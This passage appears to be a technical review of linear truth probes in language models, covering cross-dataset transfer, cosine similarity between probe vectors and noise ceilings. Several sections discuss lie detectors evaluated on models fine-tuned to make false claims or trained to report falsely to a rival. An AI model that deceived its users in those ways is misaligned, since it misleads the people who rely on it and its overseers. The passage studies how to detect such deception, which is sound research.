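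The forum study tried the largest variety of probes. It trained about 1,500 on Llama-2-13b-chat, covering eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Of the probes from layer 13 onward, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy on other datasets. The best, a difference-of-means probe trained on questions about the category of an encyclopedia entry, recovered 92.8% on average. But the datasets clustered by the paper they came from, and each paper had its own prompt style, so some of the transfer within a cluster may reflect a shared prompt format.

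### Transfer in one direction only

Sometimes *i* → *j* is high and *j* → *i* is not. Part of the gap may only reflect how easy each target is. For difference-of-means probes, and with the equal scatter assumed earlier, each probe keeps the same fraction of the target's own separation:

d′(*i* → *j*) = cosine × d′(*j* → *j*).

Suppose the cosine is 0.5, and the d′ of each dataset's own probe is 6 for *A* and 2 for *B*. Then *A* → *B* has a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76, while *B* → *A* has a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98. The relation between the two vectors is symmetric, but you can see this only by comparing each d′ with that of the target's own probe, which is twice as large in both cases.

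Some asymmetries are also real. Suppose a feature correlates with truth in *A* but varies widely in *B* regardless of truth. A probe trained on *A* uses the feature, which adds noise to its scores on *B*, while a probe trained on *B* doesn't use the feature and still works on *A*. This may explain a pattern in the forum study. Probes trained on multiple-choice questions transferred to other datasets better than probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's template statements did, but the template statements were easier to transfer to than the multiple-choice questions.

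One-way transfer can show that two datasets share a common direction. If *B* → *A* accuracy is high and *B*'s probe also works on *B*, then that probe's vector separates both datasets with the same sign. The failure of *A* → *B* must therefore come from the probe trained on *A*.

### Transfer at chance

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports many weak cells. It uses seven datasets, and its main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct:

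| Dataset | Content |
|---|---|
| NQ, SimpleQA | General-knowledge questions |
| TriviaQA, SQuAD | Questions on general topics, with a passage to read |
| BioASQ | Biology questions |
| SVAMP | Simple arithmetic problems |
| GSM8K | Harder mathematical word problems |

Probes trained on TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA transferred well to one another. Biology and mathematics did not group with the other datasets, and in most other combinations the transferred probe performed much worse than one trained on the target dataset. The other two models in the study, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results.

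Unlike the labels in cities, each label in this matrix records whether the model's own answer was correct, as judged by another language model. The model will not represent many of its wrong answers as false, so a truth feature could not identify them. A probe might instead learn to recognise unfamiliar subjects, which would help on all three factual-recall tasks but not on arithmetic. The pattern of transfer would then reflect the causes of error more than truth.

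The choice of training sets also matters. All seven datasets contain questions with model-generated answers, and none contains simple statements. Bao and colleagues trained on simple statements and found some transfer to TriviaQA in Llama-3.1-8B, and to MMLU. Their probes also transferred to conjunctions and disjunctions, with better results on conjunctions for three of the six topics. Bao and colleagues again count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so "transfer" includes some weak results. Still, poor transfer in a matrix only shows that the probes in it fail, and a training set it leaves out may work better.

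Bad labels can also produce a chance score. Some researchers test lie detectors on language models fine-tuned to make false claims. If the fine-tuning has changed what the model represents as true, a detector that doesn't flag these claims as lies is correct, but the matrix counts it as a failure. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. The median balanced accuracy of three detectors (two of them probes) was still only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models were prompted to lie, so bad labels don't fully explain the low scores.

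Sampling noise is easier to check, because more training data should reduce it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie a probe was trained on and 0.67 on new types. If sampling noise caused this gap, transfer should have improved with more data. Instead, it held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined slightly, while performance on the original type kept rising. The paper suggests that extra data fits the probe more closely to information specific to one type of lie. That would explain the decline, but it doesn't show whether the language model also has a direction that would work on every type.

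### Transfer below chance

An AUROC near 0 means that the probe vector separates true from false statements in the target dataset almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. The two datasets therefore share a linear feature that correlates with the "true" label in one and the "false" label in the other. If both datasets are labeled by factual truth, that feature cannot be truth itself. Poulis and colleagues found such scores for negated city statements in early layers, where the natural candidate for the feature is the polarity-sensitive direction t_P.

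Reversing the probe's sign would only make it fail on the training dataset instead, but another vector may work on both datasets, as t_G does for both polarities. Jayabahu shows this with a game in which a language model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The required answer is therefore the same as the true bit on ally trials and the opposite on rival trials. This means that on rival trials, a probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

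In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still linearly readable. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the true bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input and not a judgement about truth.

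A second experiment shows that the accuracy in a cell depends on the particular probe, not just on the pair of datasets. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B the same game with various system prompts. For one prompt, a probe trained on the ally trials scored 0.080 on the rival trials, while a probe trained under a different prompt scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both probes had classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so the diagonal accuracies did not predict this difference.

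The expectation-inverted dataset reverses the factual labels, so true statements carry the "lie" label. A probe that learned factual truth from it would point from true statements to false ones and score near 0 on the five kinds of truth. The observed score was 0.28, which would be 0.72 with factual labels, so the probe may have partly learned factual truth. But factual truth can't be all that matters here, since probes trained on the five kinds scored close to chance on the expectation-inverted data instead of well below it.

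Some scores fall below chance by accident. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* applied a probe for conflicts between a passage and a model's memory to 170 claims from another task, and compared it with random directions. At one layer, the middle 95% of random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. The small number of claims would by itself produce a range of only about 0.41 to 0.59. A plausible explanation for the wider range, which the paper did not test, is that the two classes differ along a few directions in which activations vary a lot, so almost any vector picks up part of that difference, with a sign set by chance. The probe's lowest scores, 0.18 and 0.22, were within the random range for their layers.

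In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.33 on the hallucination benchmark HaluEval in most of the models tested. The same probes scored between 0.51 and 0.76 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The low HaluEval scores are less likely to be due to chance because they recur across models, but they do not show which feature reverses.

If a feature's correlation with truth reverses between two datasets, training on both should largely cancel the feature's effect. Marks and Tegmark use this to explain why adding opposite statements to the training data helps. The gain from adding neg_cities could have come just from the probe seeing the word "not". Adding smaller_than to larger_than also improved average transfer, and this is a better test because neither dataset resembles the other datasets.

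### Why a matrix of failures leaves both explanations open

A common direction can exist even if every probe scores at or below chance on every other dataset. Let *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ be the differences between the mean true and mean false activations in the *n* datasets. A direction *t* puts the true mean above the false mean in dataset *i* whenever *t*·*w*ᵢ > 0. If the vectors are orthogonal, their sum does this for every dataset. More generally, if they are linearly independent, the equations *t*·*w*ᵢ = 1 have a common solution, whatever the angles between the vectors. Seven vectors among the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B are almost certain to be independent, so some direction almost certainly orders all seven pairs of means correctly.

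This is not evidence for a shared feature either. The same construction would work with randomly assigned labels, and the resulting direction might separate the classes only weakly. Like a joint probe, the direction still has to be tested on a dataset left out of training.

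## Cosine similarity between probe vectors

Researchers can also compare two probes without running either on the other's data, by measuring the angle between their vectors. The plain cosine between probe vectors *w*_A and *w*_B is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cosine = (*w*_A·*w*_B)/(|*w*_A| |*w*_B|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. The measure requires no threshold and gives one number per pair of datasets rather than two. But that number is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on the kind of probe and the amount of training data as well as on the language model.

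### What each kind of probe estimates

A difference-of-means probe uses the vector δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classic statistical classifier, also uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation coordinate varies within each class and how the coordinates vary together. Its vector, Σ⁻¹δ, has the highest d′ of any direction on the dataset used to compute it. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each entry of δ by the variance of that coordinate, so noisy coordinates count for less.

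Logistic regression gives roughly the same vector as Fisher's discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within each class. Marks and Tegmark proved that the two point in the same direction if the data are unlimited and the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. In their transfer matrices, the difference-of-means probe uses Σ⁻¹δ when they test it on its own dataset and δ when they test it on any other.

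Neuroscientists encountered the difference between δ and Σ⁻¹δ when they tried to locate brain activity from a classifier's weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give a simple example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). One sensor records a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), although the second sensor contains none of the signal. The difference of means is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in the first sensor.

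They also simulated 100 datasets from 64 sensors, with the same signal each time but differently structured noise. The weights of logistic regression correlated with the signal's true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the penalty used in training, and the weights varied a lot between datasets. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. For Fisher's discriminant, this multiplication exactly recovers the direction of δ.

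Fisher probes trained on two datasets can point in different directions even when the mean difference between true and false statements is the same in both. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and true statements differ from false ones by δ = (1, 1) on average in datasets A and B. Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 9 in A, but 9 and 1 in B. The difference-of-means vectors are identical, so their cosine is 1. The Fisher vectors are (1, 1/9) for A and (1/9, 1) for B, so their cosine is only 18/82, or about 0.22. A's Fisher probe has an AUROC of 0.60 on B, compared with 0.77 for B's own Fisher probe.

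Both cosines are correct. Truth shifts the activations identically in both datasets, but the best direction for separating true from false statements differs because the noise differs. The direction (1, 1) has an AUROC of 0.67 on both, so a common direction exists despite the cosine of 0.22.

In practice, most researchers add an L2 penalty to logistic regression, which discourages long weight vectors. When the classes are balanced, a strong penalty pulls the solution towards δ, while a weak one leaves it close to Σ⁻¹δ. We can imitate this in the example by adding a constant λ to every variance before computing the Fisher vectors:

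| λ | Cosine of the two vectors | AUROC on B, probe from B | AUROC on B, probe from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher) | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| very large (difference of means) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The cosine rises from 0.22 to 1 while the transfer score barely changes. So if researchers tune the penalty separately for each dataset, part of the angle between the vectors may come from differences in the penalty.

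The discrepancy can also go the other way. Suppose true statements differ from false ones by (1, 0) in A and by (0, 1) in B, and both datasets have a variance of 9 along the diagonal (1, −1) and 1 along the diagonal (1, 1). The difference-of-means vectors are orthogonal, and each probe is at chance on the other dataset. But the Fisher vectors are proportional to (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a cosine of 0.98, because both give little weight to the noisy direction (1, −1). The Fisher probe from A scores 0.66 on B, close to the 0.70 of B's own Fisher probe.

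Marks and Tegmark consider the difference-of-means vector δ a better estimate of the truth feature than the logistic-regression vector. If another feature's direction overlaps with that of truth, the logistic-regression vector tilts to avoid the interference, while δ is unaffected as long as the other feature is unrelated to truth in the data. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along each vector while the model judged Spanish translations, and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones). In LLaMA-2-13B, δ from cities scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression vector 0.13, although both kinds of probe classified translations about equally well. In the 70B model, the scores were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.55).

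The cosine between two difference-of-means vectors tests whether truth shifts the activations in the same way in both datasets, while the cosine between two logistic-regression vectors tests whether the same readout works for both. A study needs to report both cosines to answer both questions.

### The chance level

Two random vectors in *d* dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*. For the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B, the standard deviation is about 0.017, so even a cosine of 0.1 would be far outside the range expected by chance.

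Small cosines between probe vectors can look more meaningful than they are, because activations do not vary equally in all directions. Ying and colleagues report that their data has an effective dimensionality below 100, in a model with 8,192-dimensional activations. Even a difference of means computed from random labels would lie mostly along those few directions. With 100 equally variable dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated vectors has a standard deviation of 0.1, so about one pair in 20 would have a cosine above 0.2 or below −0.2.

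The chance level also depends on the kind of probe, because logistic regression gives relatively more weight to directions with little variance. The safest method is to measure the chance level by shuffling the labels within each dataset, retraining both probes, taking the cosine between them, and repeating this many times.

### The noise ceiling

Two estimates of the same direction will not have a cosine of 1 either, because each contains sampling noise. In a space with many dimensions, the noise in one probe vector is nearly orthogonal to the noise in the other and to the true direction. It therefore makes both vectors longer without adding much to their dot product, and the cosine falls. Let the reliability *r* of a probe vector be the share of its squared length that comes from the true vector. Then

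observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(*r*_A·*r*_B),

and the noise ceiling is √(*r*_A·*r*_B), the cosine we would expect if the true directions were identical.

If activations scatter equally in all *d* dimensions, a difference-of-means probe trained on *N* statements, half of them true, has a reliability of d′²/(d′² + 4*d*/*N*), where d′ is the separation along the true direction. With d′ = 4 and *d* = 4,096, the reliability is 0.26 for the 354 statements of sp_en_trans and 0.59 for the 1,496 of cities, so the ceiling is 0.39. If the activations varied along only 100 dimensions, the ceiling would be 0.96. Real activations are somewhere between these cases, so the ceiling has to be estimated from the data.

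The standard way to estimate it is to split a dataset into random halves, train a probe on each half, and take the cosine *c* between the two vectors. Each half has half as many statements, so the squared length of the noise is twice what it would be with the full dataset. Correcting for this gives

*r* = 2*c*/(1 + *c*).

A split-half cosine of 0.3 implies a reliability of about 0.46 for the full dataset. If the other dataset is equally noisy, the ceiling on the cosine between their probe vectors is also about 0.46. An observed cosine of 0.3 would then correspond to a true cosine of about 0.65, which is fairly strong agreement even though the observed value looks weak.

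The correction assumes that noise shrinks in proportion to the number of statements, which holds for averages but not necessarily for logistic regression. One can avoid this assumption by also training the probes for the cross-dataset comparison on half of each dataset, and dividing their cosine by √(*c*_A·*c*_B). Paired statements about the same city should also stay in the same half, because separating them makes the split-half cosine too low.

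Sampling noise alone does not explain a cosine well below the split-half ceiling. Dataset-specific correlates of truth could still contribute to the gap, because both halves of a dataset contain them and they raise the split-half cosine just as a real truth feature would.

### "Near-orthogonal" probes across seven tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* bases its claim that tasks have separate truth directions largely on plain cosines. It compares L2-penalised logistic-regression probes trained on the seven question-answering datasets described earlier, with the penalty tuned by cross-validation. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of vectors had a cosine below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal. The clearest exception was TriviaQA and NQ, whose probes had a cosine above 0.7 and also transferred well to each other's datasets. Cosines were even lower in the other models.

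"Below 0.5" is a loose definition of near-orthogonal. A cosine of 0.4 is four standard deviations above chance even if only 100 dimensions carry variance. Vectors with cosines in this range can also have a large part in common. If each vector combines a shared part with a dataset-specific part, as in the earlier calculation for cities, a cosine of 0.3 between every pair means that each vector has a cosine of √0.3, or 0.55, with the shared part. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, each vector's cosine with the shared part is 0.71.

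The paper's stated aim is to find out whether transfer fails because of real differences in how the model encodes truth or because of limited training data. A noise ceiling would help answer this, but the main text does not give one. Averaging the cosines over five runs, as the paper does, makes them more stable, but noise still lowers them. The problem from the two-coordinate example also applies. Answers to arithmetic problems and answers to trivia questions probably vary in different ways, and this alone could make the logistic-regression vectors point in different directions.

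Pairs with higher cosines also lost less AUROC in transfer, with a correlation of 0.59. The cosine and the transfer score are both calculated from the same probe vectors, and a lower cosine tends to weaken transfer whatever made the vectors differ. Noisy probes, probes that learned correlates of truth, and probes from a model with no shared feature would all produce this correlation, so it doesn't establish the paper's interpretation that the geometry causes the drop in performance.

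The correlation is also weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.00004 suggests. That value is calculated as if the 42 ordered pairs of datasets were independent points, but there are only 21 different cosines. Counting each pair once would raise the p-value to about 0.005, and even those 21 pairs aren't independent, because they come from only seven probes.

With a correlation of 0.59, the cosine accounts for 35% of the variation in transfer. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found that the plain cosine accounted for 42% to 66% of the variation in AUROC for truth probes, depending on the model and layer, but only 6% on eight general language-classification datasets. Their explanation is that the plain cosine counts all dimensions equally, including those along which the test data hardly vary and which therefore cannot affect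 the scores. Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the data addresses this.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* also argues for orthogonality on the grounds that a probe trained on all seven datasets together performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate vectors. The paper's argument is that adding overlapping vectors would cause destructive interference. Vectors with negative cosines would interfere this way, but vectors with positive cosines reinforce one another. If all seven vectors were identical, their sum would point in the same direction and classify every dataset just as well, so the similar performance does not show that the vectors are orthogonal.

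### Sparse probes

The paper also reports results for probes trained with an L1 penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The coordinates with non-zero weights are the probe's support. The supports for TriviaQA and NQ overlapped by more than 30%, while most other pairs overlapped by less than 15%. The paper presents these nearly disjoint supports as more interpretable evidence than the cosines that probes for different tasks rely on different features.

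This follows only if the L1 penalty reliably selects the same coordinates when the underlying feature is the same, and there is good reason to doubt this. Suppose two coordinates carry nearly the same signal and noise. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then produce almost identical scores and incur the same penalty, so which coordinate the probe keeps depends on chance variation in the sample. Probes trained on two halves of the same dataset could select different coordinates. If the noise in the two coordinates is instead independent, using both improves the scores, and the selection is more stable. It isn't obvious how common each case is among the 3,584 coordinates of Qwen 2.5 7B, but comparing the coordinates selected on two halves of TriviaQA would directly test whether the selection is stable.

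The percentages also depend on how sparse the probes are. If two probes each select 10% of the coordinates at random, about 10% of the coordinates selected by one will also be selected by the other. If each selects 30%, the expected overlap is about 30%. An overlap of 15% is therefore above chance in the first case and below chance in the second.

A truth direction can spread over thousands of coordinates, but an L1 probe keeps only those needed for its task. Haufe and colleagues warn that sparse weights may extract a signal that is present in many channels, and that dense weights may extract one that is present in a single channel. On Qwen, the L1 probes were about as accurate as the L2 probes, so a sparse vector and a dense vector can work about equally well on the same dataset. Finding different vectors for two datasets is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth differently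 in each.

### Directions from fifty examples

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, make a similar claim using difference-of-means vectors, which differences in covariance cannot tilt as they do logistic regression vectors. They studied five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge (school science), high-school biology from MMLU, and TruthfulQA. For each question, they took the activation for the correct answer, scaled to length 1, and subtracted the average of those for the wrong answers. They averaged these differences over about 50 questions to get the direction. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose activation scored highest along it.

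Most of the cosines between directions from different datasets were below 0.17, and none was above 0.31. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models allocate independent subspaces to different kinds of correctness. They argue that high dimensionality can't explain the low cosines, since a single concept of correctness would make all three directions strongly aligned. But a single concept would only have this effect if the directions were estimated with little noise.

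The transfer results suggest that at least one of the directions was very noisy. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions. The baseline is the answer that the model assigns the highest probability per token.

| Model | Baseline | Direction from ARC | Direction from MMLU biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 42.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 40.3% | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.0% | 60.7% | 48.7% |

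In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine similarity below 0.16, but the ARC direction was 20 points more accurate on biology questions than the biology direction itself. This suggests that the biology direction was poorly estimated, because an almost orthogonal direction would be unlikely to beat a good estimate by so much. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the estimate is noisy because MMLU provides only 10 to 30 validation examples per subject, some of them borderline. The same noise would also lower the cosine similarity, but they do not account for this when interpreting it.

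We can estimate the noise from a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) that they report. It is the length of the average displacement divided by the average standard deviation of a single coordinate across examples. Averaging *N* examples leaves noise in each of the *d* coordinates, so the SNR would be about √(*d*/*N*) even if there were no signal at all. Subtracting this contribution gives

reliability ≈ (SNR² − *d*/*N*)/SNR².

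The paper does not make this calculation. With its figures for ARC and *N* = 50, the results are:

| Model | *d* | Reported SNR | SNR from noise alone | Estimated reliability | Largest cosine between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 0.38 | below 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 0.62 | below 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 10.1 | 6.8 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
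| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 14.9 | 8.5 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Armstrong and colleagues identify Llama-3.1-8B as the model with the clearest separation between kinds of correctness. By this estimate, it also has the least reliable direction, while the model with the most reliable direction has the highest cosine similarity. Some of the apparent difference between model families may therefore come from differences in noise.

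The ceiling is even lower for comparisons with MMLU. If MMLU biology has the same signal and scatter as ARC but only 20 examples, the ceiling for ARC and biology is about 0.25 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.56 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The observed cosines were at most 0.10 and 0.31, so the true cosines would be at most 0.4 and about 0.56, which are moderate values rather than near zero.

If the formula is right, using 100 examples instead of 50 should lower the SNR from 10.0 to 8.8 in Gemma-2-2B and from 8.4 to 7.4 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, at the layers where Armstrong and colleagues made this comparison. This is because less noise would inflate the length of the average. The SNR fell only to 9.7 in Gemma and did not change in Qwen, which suggests less noise than the formula implies. But the formula understates the noise if some coordinates vary much more than others, and each comparison seems to rest on a single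 draw of examples. A split-half cosine for each of the three datasets would settle how much noise there is and would need no new data.

The case for a separate TruthfulQA direction is stronger. In Qwen-2.5-7B, its cosine with the ARC direction is only about 0.25 even after dividing by the estimated ceiling, if the two directions are equally reliable. In the three smaller models, the ARC direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points over the baseline, while TruthfulQA's own direction improved it by 38 to 45 points. Noise in the ARC direction is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because the same direction did well on biology in two of these models.

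The model may still have a shared feature that neither direction isolates. Armstrong and colleagues write that a trained probe can overfit to spurious features, whereas a difference of means cannot fit anything beyond the mean. But a difference of means still includes every feature that differs between right and wrong answers. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, so its correct answers may sound more cautious than the wrong ones, and the direction would include this difference in tone.

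Transfer from ARC was also uneven within MMLU. It raised accuracy on world history by 7 to 22 points, but lowered accuracy on chemistry in Llama-3.2-1B and on physics in both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. It is not obvious why accuracy would vary this way if the models had a single direction for factual correctness. Nor is it obvious how to predict the pattern from the cosines, since Armstrong and colleagues computed them for only one MMLU subject.

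### High cosines without a shared truth feature

Noise can only hide agreement, but a common confound can create it. The likelihood of the text is an obvious candidate. In LLaMA-2-70B it correlates strongly with truth in both cities and sp_en_trans. Imagine that the model has no shared truth feature and represents the truth of these two kinds of statement along orthogonal vectors of length *k*. Suppose that true statements in both datasets are also further along a common likelihood direction, orthogonal to the other two, by a distance *m*. The cosine between the difference-of-means vectors is then

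*m*²/(*m*² + *k*²).

If *m* is twice *k*, the cosine is 0.8. The split-half cosines could be close to 1 and the probes would transfer well in both directions, so the results for these two datasets would not reveal the problem. The negated datasets would, because their true statements tend to be less likely than their false ones. With the same lengths, the cosine between cities and neg_sp_en_trans would be −0.8. A shared truth feature would contribute positively to both cosines.

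Haufe and colleagues point out that two processes in brain recordings may occur together because the brain links them or because the experiment happened to trigger both. Telling these cases apart requires a different experiment. Similarly, truth probes need to be compared on another kind of dataset, such as the negated statements or the likely-text control, because more statements of the same kind would not separate the two explanations.

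Armstrong and colleagues found a direction that was consistent but measured the wrong thing. Their main method subtracts the activations for wrong answers, but they also tried subtracting the activation for a blank answer instead. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the resulting direction had an SNR of 49, compared with 9 for the main method, so its reliability was close to 1. But it picked the correct ARC answer only 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the model itself and 61% for the main method. Armstrong and colleagues explain that it mostly encodes the presence of an answer, whether right or wrong. Directions built this way from two datasets would probably have a high cosine similarity, since adding an answer changes the activations in much the same way in both.

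Two probe vectors can each have a fairly high cosine with a third and still be orthogonal to each other. For example, if the vectors for datasets A and C are orthogonal and the vector for B lies halfway between them, B has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. A group of datasets can therefore have a fairly high average cosine even though some pairs of vectors are orthogonal, and only the full table of pairwise cosines will show those pairs.

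## Cosine similarity weighted by the data's covariance

The plain cosine gives equal weight to every direction, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues therefore replaced it with a cosine that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. In Llama 3.3 70B, this covariance-weighted cosine predicted almost perfectly how well truth probes transferred between datasets. A later proof explains this result by showing that the measure is nearly a restatement of transfer performance, so it is limited as evidence about a shared feature.

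### What the formula measures

Let *w* be the vector of a probe trained on one dataset and *v* the vector of a probe trained on the target dataset. The covariance-weighted cosine is

*w*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*w*ᵀΣ*w* · *v*ᵀΣ*v*),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target's activations, with true and false statements taken together. If the activations varied equally and independently in all directions, this would reduce to the plain cosine.

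In the formula, *w*ᵀΣ*w* is the variance of the first probe's scores on the target statements, *v*ᵀΣ*v* is the variance of the second probe's scores, and *w*ᵀΣ*v* is the covariance between the two sets of scores. The weighted cosine is therefore the Pearson correlation between the two probes' scores, so one can find it by scoring every target statement with both probes, without computing Σ. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses the absolute value of such a correlation to compare classifiers trained on two different language models, whose activation coordinates need not correspond.

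Unlike the plain cosine, the weighted cosine can differ between *A* → *B* and *B* → *A*, because the first uses *B*'s covariance and the second uses *A*'s.

Ying and colleagues call the measure Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which invites confusion, because the better-known Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹. So does the "whitened cosine" in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026). The right choice depends on what the vectors are. Take two datasets with the same covariance and mean differences δ_A and δ_B. Their Fisher vectors are *w* = Σ⁻¹δ_A and *v* = Σ⁻¹δ_B, so

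*w*ᵀΣ*v* = δ_AᵀΣ⁻¹δ_B.

Weighting Fisher vectors by Σ gives the same answer as weighting mean differences by Σ⁻¹. But weighting logistic-regression vectors by Σ⁻¹ would give the most weight to the directions with the least variance.

### Directions along which the data hardly vary

If all the statements in a dataset have nearly the same value along some direction, a probe's weight there adds nearly the same amount to every score. This has little effect on which statements score higher, and therefore on AUROC, but plain cosine similarity still counts the weight in full.

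Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1:

| First probe | Second probe | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (1, −5) | −0.92 | 0.995 |
| (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | 0.92 | −0.995 |

In the first row, the vectors point in nearly opposite directions but rank the statements almost identically. The second coordinate has the larger weight, but it changes the scores by only about 0.5, compared with 10 for the first. In the second row, the vectors point in similar directions, but the rankings are almost exactly reversed. A coordinate with little variance can still matter if its weight is large enough. With a weight of 500 instead of 5, the second coordinate would dominate the scores, and the weighted cosine would reflect that.

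Logistic regression tends to produce this kind of disagreement. Weights along low-variance directions barely change the scores, so the training data constrain them only weakly and they mostly reflect sampling noise. The L2 penalty shrinks these weights, but Ying and colleagues used a weak one for the 70B model (10⁻⁴, chosen from values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁴). Their data have fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so two probes can differ along thousands of directions with little effect on their scores.

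*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) illustrates how unstable probe vectors can be, although its probes classify a model's progress on a task rather than truth. The study trained each of 150 probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and compared the two least similar versions. Their median cosine was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, versus 0.99 for differences of means. Any two versions shared three-quarters of their training examples, so probes trained on separate samples would probably agree less.

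The plain cosine also depends on the units of each coordinate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports plain cosines between two models' safety directions that ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on how the data were split. A few coordinates with very large values dominated these cosines, so the paper does not interpret them, and it rescales the activations first. Rescaling does not change the weighted cosine if the probe's weights are adjusted to compensate, because the probe's scores stay the same.

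### How closely the weighted cosine tracks transfer

Ying and colleagues compared both cosines with transfer AUROC across their truth and deception datasets. In a linear fit, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

Most plain cosines in the study were close to zero, even for pairs of datasets with excellent transfer. The plain cosine did not clearly distinguish definitional → empirical, where transfer was nearly perfect, from sycophantic → definitional, where transfer was weak. It still put the pairs in roughly the right order (its squared rank correlation with AUROC was 0.75), and its R² was low partly because its relationship with AUROC was not linear.

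A follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the comparison to 24 datasets. Ten concern truth or deception, six concern gender classification, and eight are general language tasks such as judging a review's sentiment. For each target dataset, they trained *v* and estimated Σ on half of the data, then measured the AUROC of *w* on the other half.

| Model and datasets | R², weighted cosine | R², plain cosine |
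|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, truth | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, truth | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, truth | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The results for the 70B model are from layer 33. At layers 20, 50 and 65, the R² of the weighted cosine on the truth datasets was between 0.96 and 0.99.

Standardising each coordinate separately is not an adequate substitute for using the full covariance. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte kept only the variance of each coordinate, R² fell to 0.44 on the truth datasets and to 0.002 on the general language tasks. Low-variance directions usually combine many coordinates, each of which may vary a lot on its own.

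The line fits almost as well on the general language tasks as on the truth datasets, though there is little reason to expect a model to use one feature for both the sentiment of a review and the topic of a news story. A close fit therefore doesn't require the datasets to share a concept.

### Why the relationship is nearly a straight line

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte prove that both quantities depend on *s*, the signed separation d′ of the first probe on the target dataset. They assume equal numbers of true and false statements, and that *v* is the target's Fisher vector, whose d′ is *z*. Let δ be the difference between the target's class means, and let Σ_within be the covariance within its classes. Scaling *w* so that its scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class leaves the cosine unchanged and makes *w*·δ equal to *s*.

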